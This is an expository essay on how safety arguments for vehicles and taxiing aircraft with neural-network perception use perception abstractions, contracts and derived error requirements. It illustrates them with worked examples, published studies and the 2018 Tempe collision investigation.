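# Abstractions of learned perception in safety arguments: what they assume and where they stop applying

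## What a perception abstraction is and how a safety argument uses it

A perception abstraction is a simple model that stands in for a sensor and the software that interprets its readings. Engineers use one to argue that a machine such as a self-driving car or a taxiing aircraft is safe when the interpreting software is a neural network. Such a network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote down. The rest of the machine is usually better understood, and control engineers have many methods for proving that a vehicle stays within bounds as long as its information about its own position is roughly right. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) point out that all of these methods would apply if the network were perfect or came with reasonable error bounds, but that real networks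 are not perfect and lack such bounds. The safety argument therefore uses a perception abstraction in place of the missing bounds. Showing that the real camera and network match the abstraction is a separate task, and usually a harder one.

### One control loop

Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A camera takes pictures of the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses this system against two safety requirements. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

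Systems like this run in a cycle. In the notation of Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, one turn of the cycle has four steps:

- **o = g(s, e).** The sensor g produces an observation o, here a picture. The picture depends on the state s, which is the true situation (distance and angle), and on the environment condition e, which is anything outside the state that affects perception, such as low sun, rain or a dirty lens.
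- **ŝ = h(o).** The network h turns the picture into an estimate ŝ of the state.
- **u = π(ŝ).** The controller π computes an action u, here a steering command, from the estimate alone.
- **s′ = f(s, u).** The dynamics f, which describe how the aircraft moves, give the next state s′. The camera then takes its next picture from the new position.

An invented example shows how an estimation error affects the aircraft's next position. Let the state s be only the distance from the line, positive to the right, and let the controller move the aircraft back by half the estimated distance ŝ, so that s′ = s − ŝ/2. The aircraft is 6 metres to the right. If the network reports 5 metres, the next position is 3.5 metres, and the one-metre error does no harm. If a low sun makes the network report −5, which means 5 metres to the left, the controller steers right and the aircraft ends up at 8.5 metres, off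 the taxiway, even though only the error e has changed and the starting state and controller are the same.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) describes the same loop, in different notation, for a lane-keeping car. Its e includes the lighting, the road surface and the type of lane marking. The paper concedes that for a real car nobody may know the complete list, or exactly how each item changes the image, and concludes that trying to prove anything mathematically about the sensor makes no sense.

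### Why the camera and the network go together

The controller and the dynamics are tractable, but g and h are hard to analyze. A perception abstraction therefore replaces h(g(s, e)) with a direct map from states to estimates. Some abstractions give a set M(s) of the estimates that perception may produce in state s. Others give the probability α(s, ŝ) that perception outputs ŝ when the true state is s.

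Either way, the analysis no longer includes the picture, and it usually leaves out e as well (Hsieh and colleagues keep e as an input to M). The variation from sun and rain now appears as the width of a set or the spread of a distribution. This is convenient, but nobody can tell from the formula whether M was built from fair-weather data or from data in all weathers, because both produce the same type of mathematical object.

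One reason to leave the image out of the analysis is its size. TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image. With the usual 256 levels for each number, there are more than 10^500,000 possible images, too many to check one by one. Other methods exist, but Păsăreanu and colleagues note that formal safety proofs for the whole loop, which researchers have obtained for systems with low-dimensional sensor readings, become intractable when the sensor produces images. Analysing the network alone would not be enough anyway, because safety also depends on which images the camera produces in each state, and no equation describes that.

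The other reason is that verification needs a statement of correct behaviour to verify against. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules seem to capture such a category only in part, and people need examples as well. Yet ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, assumes that engineers have specified each component's safety requirements completely. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which, read literally, excludes a man lying in the road. It proposes "person" instead, to get closer to the intent, but still describes an unambiguous definition as an open issue. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the training data as an implicit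 specification, but adds that neither the data nor the requirement behind them is mathematically precise.

Requirements on states are much easier to write. As Hsieh and colleagues observe, a "lane" is hard to define by pixel intensities, while the requirement that the car stay in its lane is fairly obvious. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a similar example for pedestrians: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. This requirement mentions distances and positions rather than pixels, but it still contains the word "pedestrian", so the people who label the test data have to decide what counts as one.

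### What perception must do and what it did

In this literature, an "abstraction" can be a model of required behaviour, which is what perception must do for the system to be safe, or of observed behaviour, which is what perception did on some collection of data. Either model can be a map from states to estimates, so the two are easy to confuse.

The invented aircraft shows the difference between required and observed behaviour. After each step its position must lie between −8 and 8 metres. Since s′ = s − ŝ/2, the estimate in state s must lie between 2s − 16 and 2s + 16. At 6 metres from the line this allows anything from −4 to 28. At 8 metres it allows anything from 0 to 32, so the estimate can be as much as 24 metres too high but must not put the aircraft on the wrong side of the line. Engineers can work out this required behaviour without a camera or a network. To learn the observed behaviour,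 they would take many pictures from 6 metres out and run the network on them, which doesn't involve the controller. They might find that the estimates fell between 4.5 and 7.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and their co-authors published a study of each kind in 2023, both about aircraft that taxi by camera. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, they left out the camera and the network and used the controller and the dynamics to compute the weakest condition on perception, which a perception component satisfies if and only if the system containing it is safe. This condition doesn't show whether any actual network satisfies it, and they call a formal check of that infeasible. In the closed-loop study, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, counted how often it reported each position for each true position, and used the frequencies as α. These frequencies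 describe TaxiNet on those images, and determining whether the aircraft is safe with such a network requires a further calculation with the controller and the dynamics.

Software engineers know an older form of this confusion. The University of Washington's *Optative vs. indicative moods*, a lecture slide on software specifications, cites Jackson's observation that specifications often mix statements of fact with statements of wish. Its example is that everyone on the escalator is wearing shoes. The designer can ignore bare feet if this is a fact, but if it is a wish, the question of what happens when somebody barefoot steps on is still open. A companion slide, the University of Washington's *Principle of Uniform Mood*, recommends keeping the two kinds of statement entirely separate, and notes that both kinds will be true if the software works correctly. This explains why the mistake is common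 and hard to notice in arguments about perception. "The position error is below 1 metre" may begin as the condition under which somebody proved the aircraft safe, and a later document may cite it as though somebody had measured it, with nothing to expose the mistake while the network performs well.

A complete argument needs both kinds of statement and a link between them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, make the link explicit with two conditions on the set M(s):

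- **Conformance:** M(s) contains every estimate that the real perception produces in state s, under a stated range of environment conditions.
- **Correctness:** the system meets its safety requirement when M takes the place of perception.

An abstraction that conforms is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real component does and possibly more. Every run of the real system is therefore also a run of the model, so if no run of the model leaves the taxiway, no real run does either. Conformance alone is easy to achieve by making M(s) very large, but correctness then fails because M(s) includes estimates that steer the aircraft onto the grass.

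For a requirement that engineers can check one step at a time, as in the invented example, the two conditions fit in one line. Let O(s) be the estimates that real perception can produce in state s, and Q(s) the estimates that the system can tolerate there. Then M has to satisfy

O(s) ⊆ M(s) ⊆ Q(s).

The right-hand inclusion is a mathematical question about π and f, while the left-hand one depends on cameras, weather and a trained network, and the support for it comes from tests. Miao and colleagues, who use the same two conditions, note that earlier work validated conformance only empirically. Their simulations of adaptive cruise control suggest that empirical support may not be enough to ensure safety. In 45 scenarios where perception errors had led to a safety violation, a correction built on a contract learned from data restored safety in 33. They tentatively attribute the failures to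 places where the learned model did not conform.

Some abstractions combine observed and required behaviour in a single object. Hsieh and colleagues place the centre of each set by regression on the network's actual outputs, then make the set as large as safety permits. The width is therefore a requirement, not a measured bound on the network's error. They measure separately how often the network stays inside the set. Agreement could exceed 90 per cent under some conditions but was poor in certain parts of the state space.

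### From a model to the real system

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, which are statements that could be true or false, and evidence, such as proofs, test results and reviews. Evidence supports the narrowest claims, which in turn support broader ones. An assumption is a condition that the argument needs but does not establish. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents such an argument for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. One of its claims is that the requirements on the network correctly develop the safety requirements that the system design assigned to it. The evidence for this claim is a Fagan inspection, a formal group review of documents. A separate claim is that the network's observed behaviour satisfies the requirements on it.

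Arguments that rest on test data use a few more terms. Sampling is independent when the choice of one test image does not affect the choice of the next, so ten consecutive frames of a video are not ten independent samples. Data are representative when they come from the same distribution as the inputs the system meets in operation. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the inputs in operation, as when engineers test in summer and the aircraft taxies in winter. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions for which engineers design the system, such as dry taxiways in daylight. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) derives requirements on perception from an analysis of the hazards that can arise within the ODD.

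Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a general rule for getting from a result about a model to a claim about the world:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (c ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letter c replaces the original's u because u already stands for the action in the control loop.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the taxiway study |
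|---|---|---|
| m | the model | the loop with α in place of camera and network |
| x | offline artefacts: data and other material from before operation | the 11,108 labelled images |
| Ĝ | abstract guarantee, a property of the model | "in the model, the chance of leaving the taxiway is at most p" |
| w | the real system | the aircraft, its camera and TaxiNet |
| e | the environment conditions in operation | the light and weather on the taxiway |
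| c | the whole configuration (w, e, m, x) | all of the above together |
| A | the assumptions, which connect model and world | "the images are representative", among others |
| G | operational guarantee, a property of the real system | "the aircraft's chance of leaving the taxiway is at most p" |

Verification software can check the first bracket but not the second, because A concerns the real aircraft and weather as well as the model. In the taxiway study, Păsăreanu and colleagues state two such assumptions, that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. The argument also relies on others, for example that their simple discrete model of the aircraft's movement is accurate enough.

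If A is false, G may still be true and the aircraft safe, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so. Peper and colleagues draw this consequence for a system that moves to a new environment, where a guarantee from the old one has no meaningful value until someone reconciles the two.

The rule holds only when A is strong enough to extend the guarantee to the real system, and that needs its own argument. An assumption can be strong enough and still be useless. If A is "perception is always good enough to keep this aircraft on the taxiway", the guarantee extends to the real system, but only because A already assumes it. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin require that an assumption be both satisfiable and falsifiable, which rules out phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably". The circular assumption still passes that test, since an aircraft leaving the taxiway would falsify it. A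 useful assumption must also be one that somebody can check before the system fails. "No distribution shift" is better in this respect, because engineers can compare the images from operation with the test images.

### How published work states its assumptions

The same three researchers surveyed how often such assumptions appear in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems (systems where software controls something physical). Of these papers, 43 concerned verification, 36 control, and 25 runtime assurance (checks and safeguards during operation). The researchers extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, which they applied 637 times in all. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5 per cent of those 637 labels, or about 54, and modelling accounted for 53.8 per cent.

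Safety was the most frequent type of guarantee in the survey by Li and colleagues, with 27 per cent of the guarantee tags. Perception had a smaller share among the assumptions behind safety guarantees than among those behind guarantees of performance or feasibility (that a workable plan exists at all), even though a missed obstacle is a standard way for such a system to become unsafe. They conclude that papers often leave the connection between reliable perception and safety implicit or underspecified, and recommend stating and testing it. Work they cite by Yang and Ozay on missing sensor readings shows that the connection can be stated, because its safety proof explicitly requires that at most k readings be missing in every window of m.

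These figures should be read with caution, partly because labelling by hand involves judgement. The survey notes that its broad "system abstraction" tag, the largest at 35.5 per cent, may have absorbed assumptions that belonged under perception. That is a serious concern here because a perception abstraction could carry either label. The survey also selected papers with explicit guarantees, so its sample probably overrepresents modelling and verification and underrepresents studies of perception or deployment. The 8.5 per cent share would be easier to interpret beside a count of how many of the 104 papers dealt with learned perception, since the others had no reason to make assumptions about it. The finding about safety guarantees is more informative than the overall share, but it too describes only what was written in the papers. Page limits and academic writing habits could account for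 part of the gap, and engineers who deploy such systems may keep fuller records.

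## Requirements on perception: how they are derived and what they justify

A safety requirement on a vehicle is usually about crashes, while a test result for its object detector is about images. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) illustrate this gap with two claims from an earlier template for safety arguments. The first is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. The second is that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how to get from the detection rate to the crash rate, so it can't be used to judge whether 87 per cent is good enough.

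Engineers can derive a limit on the detector's errors from an acceptable crash rate. For simpler systems, software can use the controller and the dynamics to compute the behaviour required of perception.

### From a crash rate to a limit on missed detections

The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template that Salay and colleagues propose for the part of a safety argument between the vehicle and the detector. Every claim in it is an upper limit on a probability, and every step down is a formula that relates one limit to the limits below it. Generalising from test results, which is never a strict deduction, happens only at the bottom. The argument goes down in five steps:

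1. **Set a limit for the vehicle.** The top claim limits the probability γ that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash due to misperception. It assumes that everything except the detector works as designed.
2. **Divide the limit among hazards.** Each hazard pairs a driving situation with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. The limits for the hazards add up, and a remainder γ_res covers the hazards that nobody listed, so γ ≥ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + …
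3. **Split each hazard into three factors.** These are how often the situation occurs, how often the dangerous misperceptions occur in that situation, and how often the two together end in a crash. The limit for the hazard must be at least their product.
4. **Separate the conditions that affect only perception.** Lighting or crowding can change the error rate without changing how the vehicle ought to drive. The argument treats each such condition separately and weights it by its frequency.
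5. **Go from sequences to single frames.** A frame is one sensor reading with the detector's output for it. A formula gives the probability of a dangerous sequence from the probability of an error in one frame, which testers can measure.

In the worked example, a vehicle approaches a stopped car at no more than 40 km/h. The neural network PointPillars processes lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light) ten times a second to detect objects. A tracker keeps a record of objects between frames and drops one after nine consecutive missed detections. The test data come from KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, so the operational design domain is clear summer daytime driving in a small city.

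The hazard is that the detector misses the stopped car and the vehicle stops braking. From a physical analysis and simulations, Salay and colleagues conclude that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds, with the vehicle accelerating in the meantime. That is five frames. Since the tracker covers the first nine misses, the detector has to miss the car at least 14 times during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. If p is the probability of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is the sum, for l from 14 to 55, of

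(55 choose l) · p^l · (1 − p)^(55 − l).

| Quantity | Value in the example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that nobody listed (γ_res) | left open | judgement that the hazard analysis is complete |
| Situations per moment of driving | 0.0022 | assumption of a stopped car at every intersection, 500 m apart |
| Misses needed for a crash | 14 | physical analysis, simulation and the tracker's design |
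| Crash, given the situation and 14 misses | 1 | deliberately pessimistic choice |
| Share of crowded scenes | at most 0.043 | count in the test data |
| Misses per frame, ordinary scenes | at most 0.067 | test on 1,479 frames |
| Misses per frame, crowded scenes | at most 0.110 | test on 67 frames |
| 14 or more misses per approach | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ ordinary, 2.06 × 10⁻³ crowded | calculation, provided that misses are independent |
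| Crash per moment of driving | γ_res + 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ | multiplication and addition |

The deductive part of the argument is ordinary probability theory and would hold for any detector. The last figure is small, but a moment in this example lasts only a tenth of a second. With a stopped car every 500 metres, the limit is one crash per 10,000 approaches or so, which is one per 5,000 kilometres. This upper limit is somewhat pessimistic and comes from a demonstration of the method, so the real rate could be much lower.

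Crowded scenes account for nearly nine-tenths of the limit, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them (4.5 per cent) than in ordinary scenes (5.2 per cent). This is because the crowded sample is small, with only three misses in 67 frames, so the margin for sampling error is wide. Even that margin is probably too narrow, because it relies on an approximation that is inaccurate with so few misses. An exact calculation would put the upper end near 0.15 instead of 0.11, which would make the final limit about 15 times higher.

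The same formulas can be used in reverse to derive a requirement from a target. If the 14 misses may occur at most once in 100 million approaches, the miss rate per frame has to stay below about 3.7 per cent. Going from 6.7 to 3.7 per cent is a modest improvement for a detector, but in the formula it makes the dangerous sequence more than a thousand times rarer. This large effect depends entirely on the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that assumption for typical cars but concede that it fails for unusual ones, which the detector is likely to keep missing once it has missed them.

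Other steps also rest on judgement. The argument holds only if the 14-miss pattern includes every sequence that could cause a crash. In the example it does, but only because the analysis assumes that a detected car's position and speed are always correct. For hazards that nobody listed, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from the US road safety regulator's typology of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 per cent describes human drivers and, as they point out, applies to an automated vehicle only if data about human-caused crashes carry over. It is also a share of crashes, so it must be multiplied by a total crash rate to give a probability per moment of driving.

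### Computing the requirement without the network

In ISCaP, analysts have to find the dangerous sequences themselves. Software can find all of them if the system is simple enough to model with a finite number of states, and Păsăreanu and colleagues do this for the taxiing aircraft in their work on assumption generation. In their smallest model, the aircraft is in the left, middle or right band of the taxiway and points left, straight or right, which gives nine combinations of position and heading and nine possible estimates. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right.

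The controller and the dynamics together form a labelled transition system, which is a set of states with labelled steps between them. Some labels are true positions and some are estimates. The researchers first check that the model is safe when every estimate is correct, so that any remaining danger must come from perception. Then they let perception report anything at all, however wrong, and run an algorithm that in outline does the following:

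1. Add an error state, which the model enters when the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.
2. Hide all steps except true positions and estimates.
3. Work backwards from the error state. If a step that perception cannot influence leads from some state to the error, treat that state as an error too. Afterwards only an estimate can lead into the error state.
4. Merge states that the visible steps cannot tell apart, and treat a merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
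5. Permit everything that the model never does, since it can do no harm, and delete the error state.

The smaller transition system that remains is the weakest condition on perception, which the researchers call the assumption. It contains every safe sequence of positions and estimates and no unsafe ones.

The researchers also extract simpler rules from the full assumption, one for each true state of the aircraft. For example, an aircraft in the right-hand band that points to the right has to turn left, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and a right turn would turn it too far. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, and the rule allows all of them. One is correct, one has only the heading wrong, and one has only the band wrong. If the aircraft is in the right-hand band but points straight ahead, six of the nine estimates are acceptable. Such rules,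 which list the allowed estimates for each state, are a simple kind of perception contract. A perception component that obeys all of them also satisfies the full assumption, and the study's industrial partner uses them to help derive requirements for the network.

The method copes with finer models too. With 101 distance bands the network has 303 possible outputs, and the model of the controller and the dynamics has 92,709 states. The assumption has only 301, and a laptop computed it in 82 seconds. (These figures are for a version of the assumption that refers to estimates alone.)

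The estimates-only version exists because the aircraft's true position is unknown during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose it as a runtime monitor that would stop the system as soon as the network's outputs left the safe sequences. The monitor can work without the true position because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, so its position can be worked out from the commands so far, as in dead reckoning. In the nine-position model, the monitor has seven states, one for each position the aircraft can reach without an error. If a gust of wind or a slippery patch moves the real aircraft away from its modelled position, the monitor still checks the estimates against the modelled one.

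### The two premises

The derivations above belong to an argument with two premises:

1. If perception meets requirement R throughout domain D, the system is safe in D.
2. Perception meets R throughout D.

Therefore, the system is safe in D.

In the probabilistic version, "safe" means the crash probability stays below a limit, and R is a limit on error rates. The argument is valid in both versions, so if the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false.

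Assumption generation establishes premise 1 for the model, but not premise 2, because the network is not an input to the algorithm. ISCaP also derives premise 1, but leaves the claim about errors per frame to a separate argument about the detector. The miss rates from KITTI are evidence for premise 2 only for frames like those in KITTI.

The domain D must also be the same in both premises. If engineers derive R for vehicles at 40 km/h or less on dry roads and then test the detector on motorway data, each premise may be true of its own domain, but the two together support no conclusion about either domain.

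Premise 1 can be true but useless, because R may be unachievable. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption about estimates alone can turn out to be empty, meaning that no sequence of estimates guarantees safety. Premise 1, "if perception meets R, the system is safe", is then true only because perception can never meet R. In a milder case, they used measured error rates for two versions of TaxiNet to calculate how likely the network was to break the assumption during a run. For both versions the probability approached 1 as the run got longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate one. A network like this eventually violates premise 2. The monitor would then stop the system, and somebody would still have to decide what a real aircraft should do next. The remedy need not be a better network, since a more error-tolerant controller or a lower speed would change R.

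Premise 1 can also fail because the model of the controller or the vehicle is wrong. The stopped-car example assumes that the vehicle can brake at 2.86 metres per second squared in an emergency. Suppose a damp road reduces this to 2.5. By the same physics, the shortest dangerous interruption falls from 0.48 to about 0.38 seconds, or four frames, so 13 misses are enough to cause a crash. The limit on the crash probability roughly triples, although the detector and its measured miss rates haven't changed. Testing on lidar data would not reveal this error.

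An omission from the state is harder to notice. The state in the taxiway model has no variable for a truck on the taxiway, so the aircraft could hit one even if the network reported distance and heading perfectly. If "safe" means only staying on the taxiway without turning too far, premise 1 is still true, but the conclusion is much weaker than a reader might think. If "safe" also means not hitting things, premise 1 is false. Adding the truck to the state would also change R, and TaxiNet could not meet the new requirement because it has no output for other objects.

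The computation does not reveal such an omission. The algorithm checks every sequence of modelled states, which can give the impression that it has covered everything. ISCaP at least includes an explicit remainder, γ_res, for what the analysts left out. But giving it a value requires estimating how often hazards the analysts did not think of will occur, and the worked example gives no value.

### The Tempe collision

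On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system into a Volvo and was testing it with a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would cross in front of the vehicle until it was too late.

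The software predicted where an object would go from the object's class and earlier positions. If it classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it normally assigned the object the goal of following the lane. It assigned no goal to an object of the class "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
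|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the vehicle's path |

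The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB does not analyse the crash in terms of two premises. It found Uber's procedures for assessing risk inadequate, so Uber may never have written down a requirement R. We can still ask which premise each failure would have undermined.

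If R required the correct class, the wrong classes count against premise 2. But R might plausibly have required only that perception detect every object near the road and report its position. The recorded data suggest that perception came close to meeting that requirement for more than five seconds, and a test that counted missed objects would have found little wrong. Premise 1 fails for this R, because the rest of the system also needed the class to stay the same long enough for the software to build up a history. The rule that discarded the history was a design decision, not something a network had learned. The tracker in the stopped-car example has a comparable weakness, since it drops a car after nine misses, but the analysts knew about this and built it into the requirement.

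The design also did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software had a pedestrian class and could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed if it classified her as a pedestrian continuously, but its model of pedestrians did not include the goal of crossing there. This omission from the modelled state bears on premise 1, because nothing in such a model would lead to a special requirement for perceiving a person in the middle of the block.

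Restricting D to roads where nobody jaywalks might save premise 1, but the conclusion would then no longer apply to the road in Tempe. Uber did restrict its tests there by speed, type of road and weather, but the NTSB lists no restriction concerning pedestrians. When the city counted people along that stretch on one day in June 2018, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, though a musical event nearby probably raised the numbers. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, so even long experience with a route may not reveal an omission of this kind.

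The braking rules are also relevant to premise 1. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted a collision, but it did not brake. Even without the one-second delay, the design limits on braking were too tight to prevent the collision. Deceleration could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so the vehicle would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7.

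Uber relied on the operator to intervene in such emergencies. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. A version of premise 1 that assumed an attentive operator was therefore false that evening, regardless of how perception performed.

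Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. Both changes make the rest of the system more tolerant of perception errors, so they repair premise 1. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also describes a simulation in which Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The NTSB does not describe an independent check of this result. The new version also contained other changes, including whatever improved the classification, so the simulation can't show how much of the gain came from better perception and how much from greater tolerance of perception errors.

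## Bounds on perception error, worst-case and statistical

Engineers usually check whether a real network meets its perception requirements by bounding its error. A worst-case bound covers every estimate that perception can produce in a stated range of states and environment conditions. A statistical bound covers a new estimate with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, and doesn't limit how large the remaining errors can be. Either kind can appear in a document as "at most 2 metres", so the writer of the safety argument has to state which one is meant.

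### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a worst-case bound that comes with a safety proof. It is a map M from states to sets of allowed estimates that meets the conformance and correctness conditions from earlier. In the full definition by Li and colleagues, conformance must hold for every state in a set S and every environment condition in a set E. Correctness must hold for every run from a set S₀ of starting states, whichever allowed estimate occurs at each step.

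If S contains every state that the real system can reach from S₀ under the conditions E, then every real run is also a run of the model, and the real system is safe.

Li and colleagues say that S can be a crude guess at the states the system can reach, even one that is much too large. This keeps the condition on S from being circular, since nobody knows the reachable states until the proof is finished. Take the invented aircraft from earlier, with s′ = s − ŝ/2, and let the contract allow errors of up to b metres, so that M(s) runs from s − b to s + b. If the aircraft starts within 8 metres of the line, its next position is at most (8 + b)/2 metres from it. That is no more than 8 metres for any b up to 8, so the guess S = [−8, 8] works. With b = 2, the aircraft stays much closer than required. It is within 5 metres of the line after one step and within 3.5 after two, and the bound approaches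 2 metres with further steps.

This calculation covers only correctness. In the earlier low-sun example, the network was wrong by 11 metres, which is more than any workable b. Testers might come across such a picture, but they can't show by sampling that none exists. In the experiments below, researchers therefore prove correctness and only estimate conformance.

### Lane keeping and crop rows

In the earliest of these experiments, from 2021, Hsieh and colleagues simulated a small electric car that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. They considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre and headings up to 15 degrees off, and divided these states into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell they generated at least 300 images of two-, four- and six-lane roads in daylight and at dawn.

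Each allowed set was centred on the network's typical output. An optimisation program found the estimate nearest the centre that would make the controller break the safety requirement, and the set's radius was kept just below that distance. A program checker, CBMC, then confirmed that the controller's actual C code met the requirement with the contract in place of the network. This did not establish how often the real network's estimates fell inside the sets.

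In the finest grid, the network's estimates fell within the radius allowed by the proof more than 90 per cent of the time in several cells. A diagonal band of cells scored badly, including those where the car is in the middle of its lane and points straight ahead, because the proof required more than staying in the lane. It required that a combined measure of distance and heading error never increase from one step to the next. A car with almost no error has no room for any increase, so the allowed radius shrinks towards zero and almost every real estimate falls outside it. When the researchers replaced the combined measure with distance alone, the bad band moved to the line where the distance is zero, as expected if the requirement was the cause. A low score can therefore result from a strict requirement as well as from a poor network, and the score alone doesn't show which.

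The second system was a farm robot that drives between two rows of plants and hits them if it strays more than 22.8 centimetres from the middle. The simulated fields contained corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Scores were again low in a band around the ideal position and better on finer grids.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading these scores as probabilities that the vehicle is safe. They sampled positions evenly within each cell, whereas a real car spends most of its time in a few of them. The scores also depend on the mix of conditions. They rose when the same network and lane-keeping contract were tested on two-lane roads only.

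### Landing and drone gates

Li and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in 2023. They made the contract large enough to contain most of what perception did, and then removed environment conditions until they could prove the system safe. Their main example was a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and angles. The aircraft has to stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes around its approach path. The method repeats three steps:

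1. Sample states and conditions, run perception on them, and fit a centre and a radius to the estimates so that the contract contains a chosen share of them.
2. Compute every state that the aircraft could reach if any allowed estimate may occur at each step. This is called reachability analysis.
3. If all these states lie inside the boxes, stop. If at some moment all of them lie outside, report a counterexample. Otherwise split the starting states into smaller groups, remove conditions where perception was far off, and go back to step 1.

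For the landing, the researchers varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the method had removed many of the darkest and brightest conditions. It had also removed a region with almost normal ambient light and the sun at roughly 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. In dimmer ambient light, sunlight from the same angles made up for the dimness, and perception worked reliably. A limit on brightness alone, or on sun angle alone, would therefore admit unsafe conditions or exclude safe ones.

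The second example was a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its simulator could render photorealistic views of the researchers' laboratory with different amounts of fog and light.

| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the state | 6 | 12 |
| Target share of estimates inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share in the samples used to fit it | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share along simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
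| Unsafe runs in the conditions that remained | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in the conditions removed | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows suggest that the method separates good conditions from bad ones quite well. For a wider range of starting positions, it also found a combination of starts and conditions in which all 30 simulated landings broke the requirement.

The definition of conformance requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, but the researchers aimed for 90 or 70 per cent. They used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to relate the measured share to the true one. With n samples, the true share is at least the measured share minus √(ln(1/δ)/2n), with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of one percentage point with δ = 0.1 per cent requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract fixed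 before the samples are drawn, whereas this method fits and scores the contract on the same samples. The effect is probably small with so many samples, but scoring the contract on a separate set would avoid the problem.

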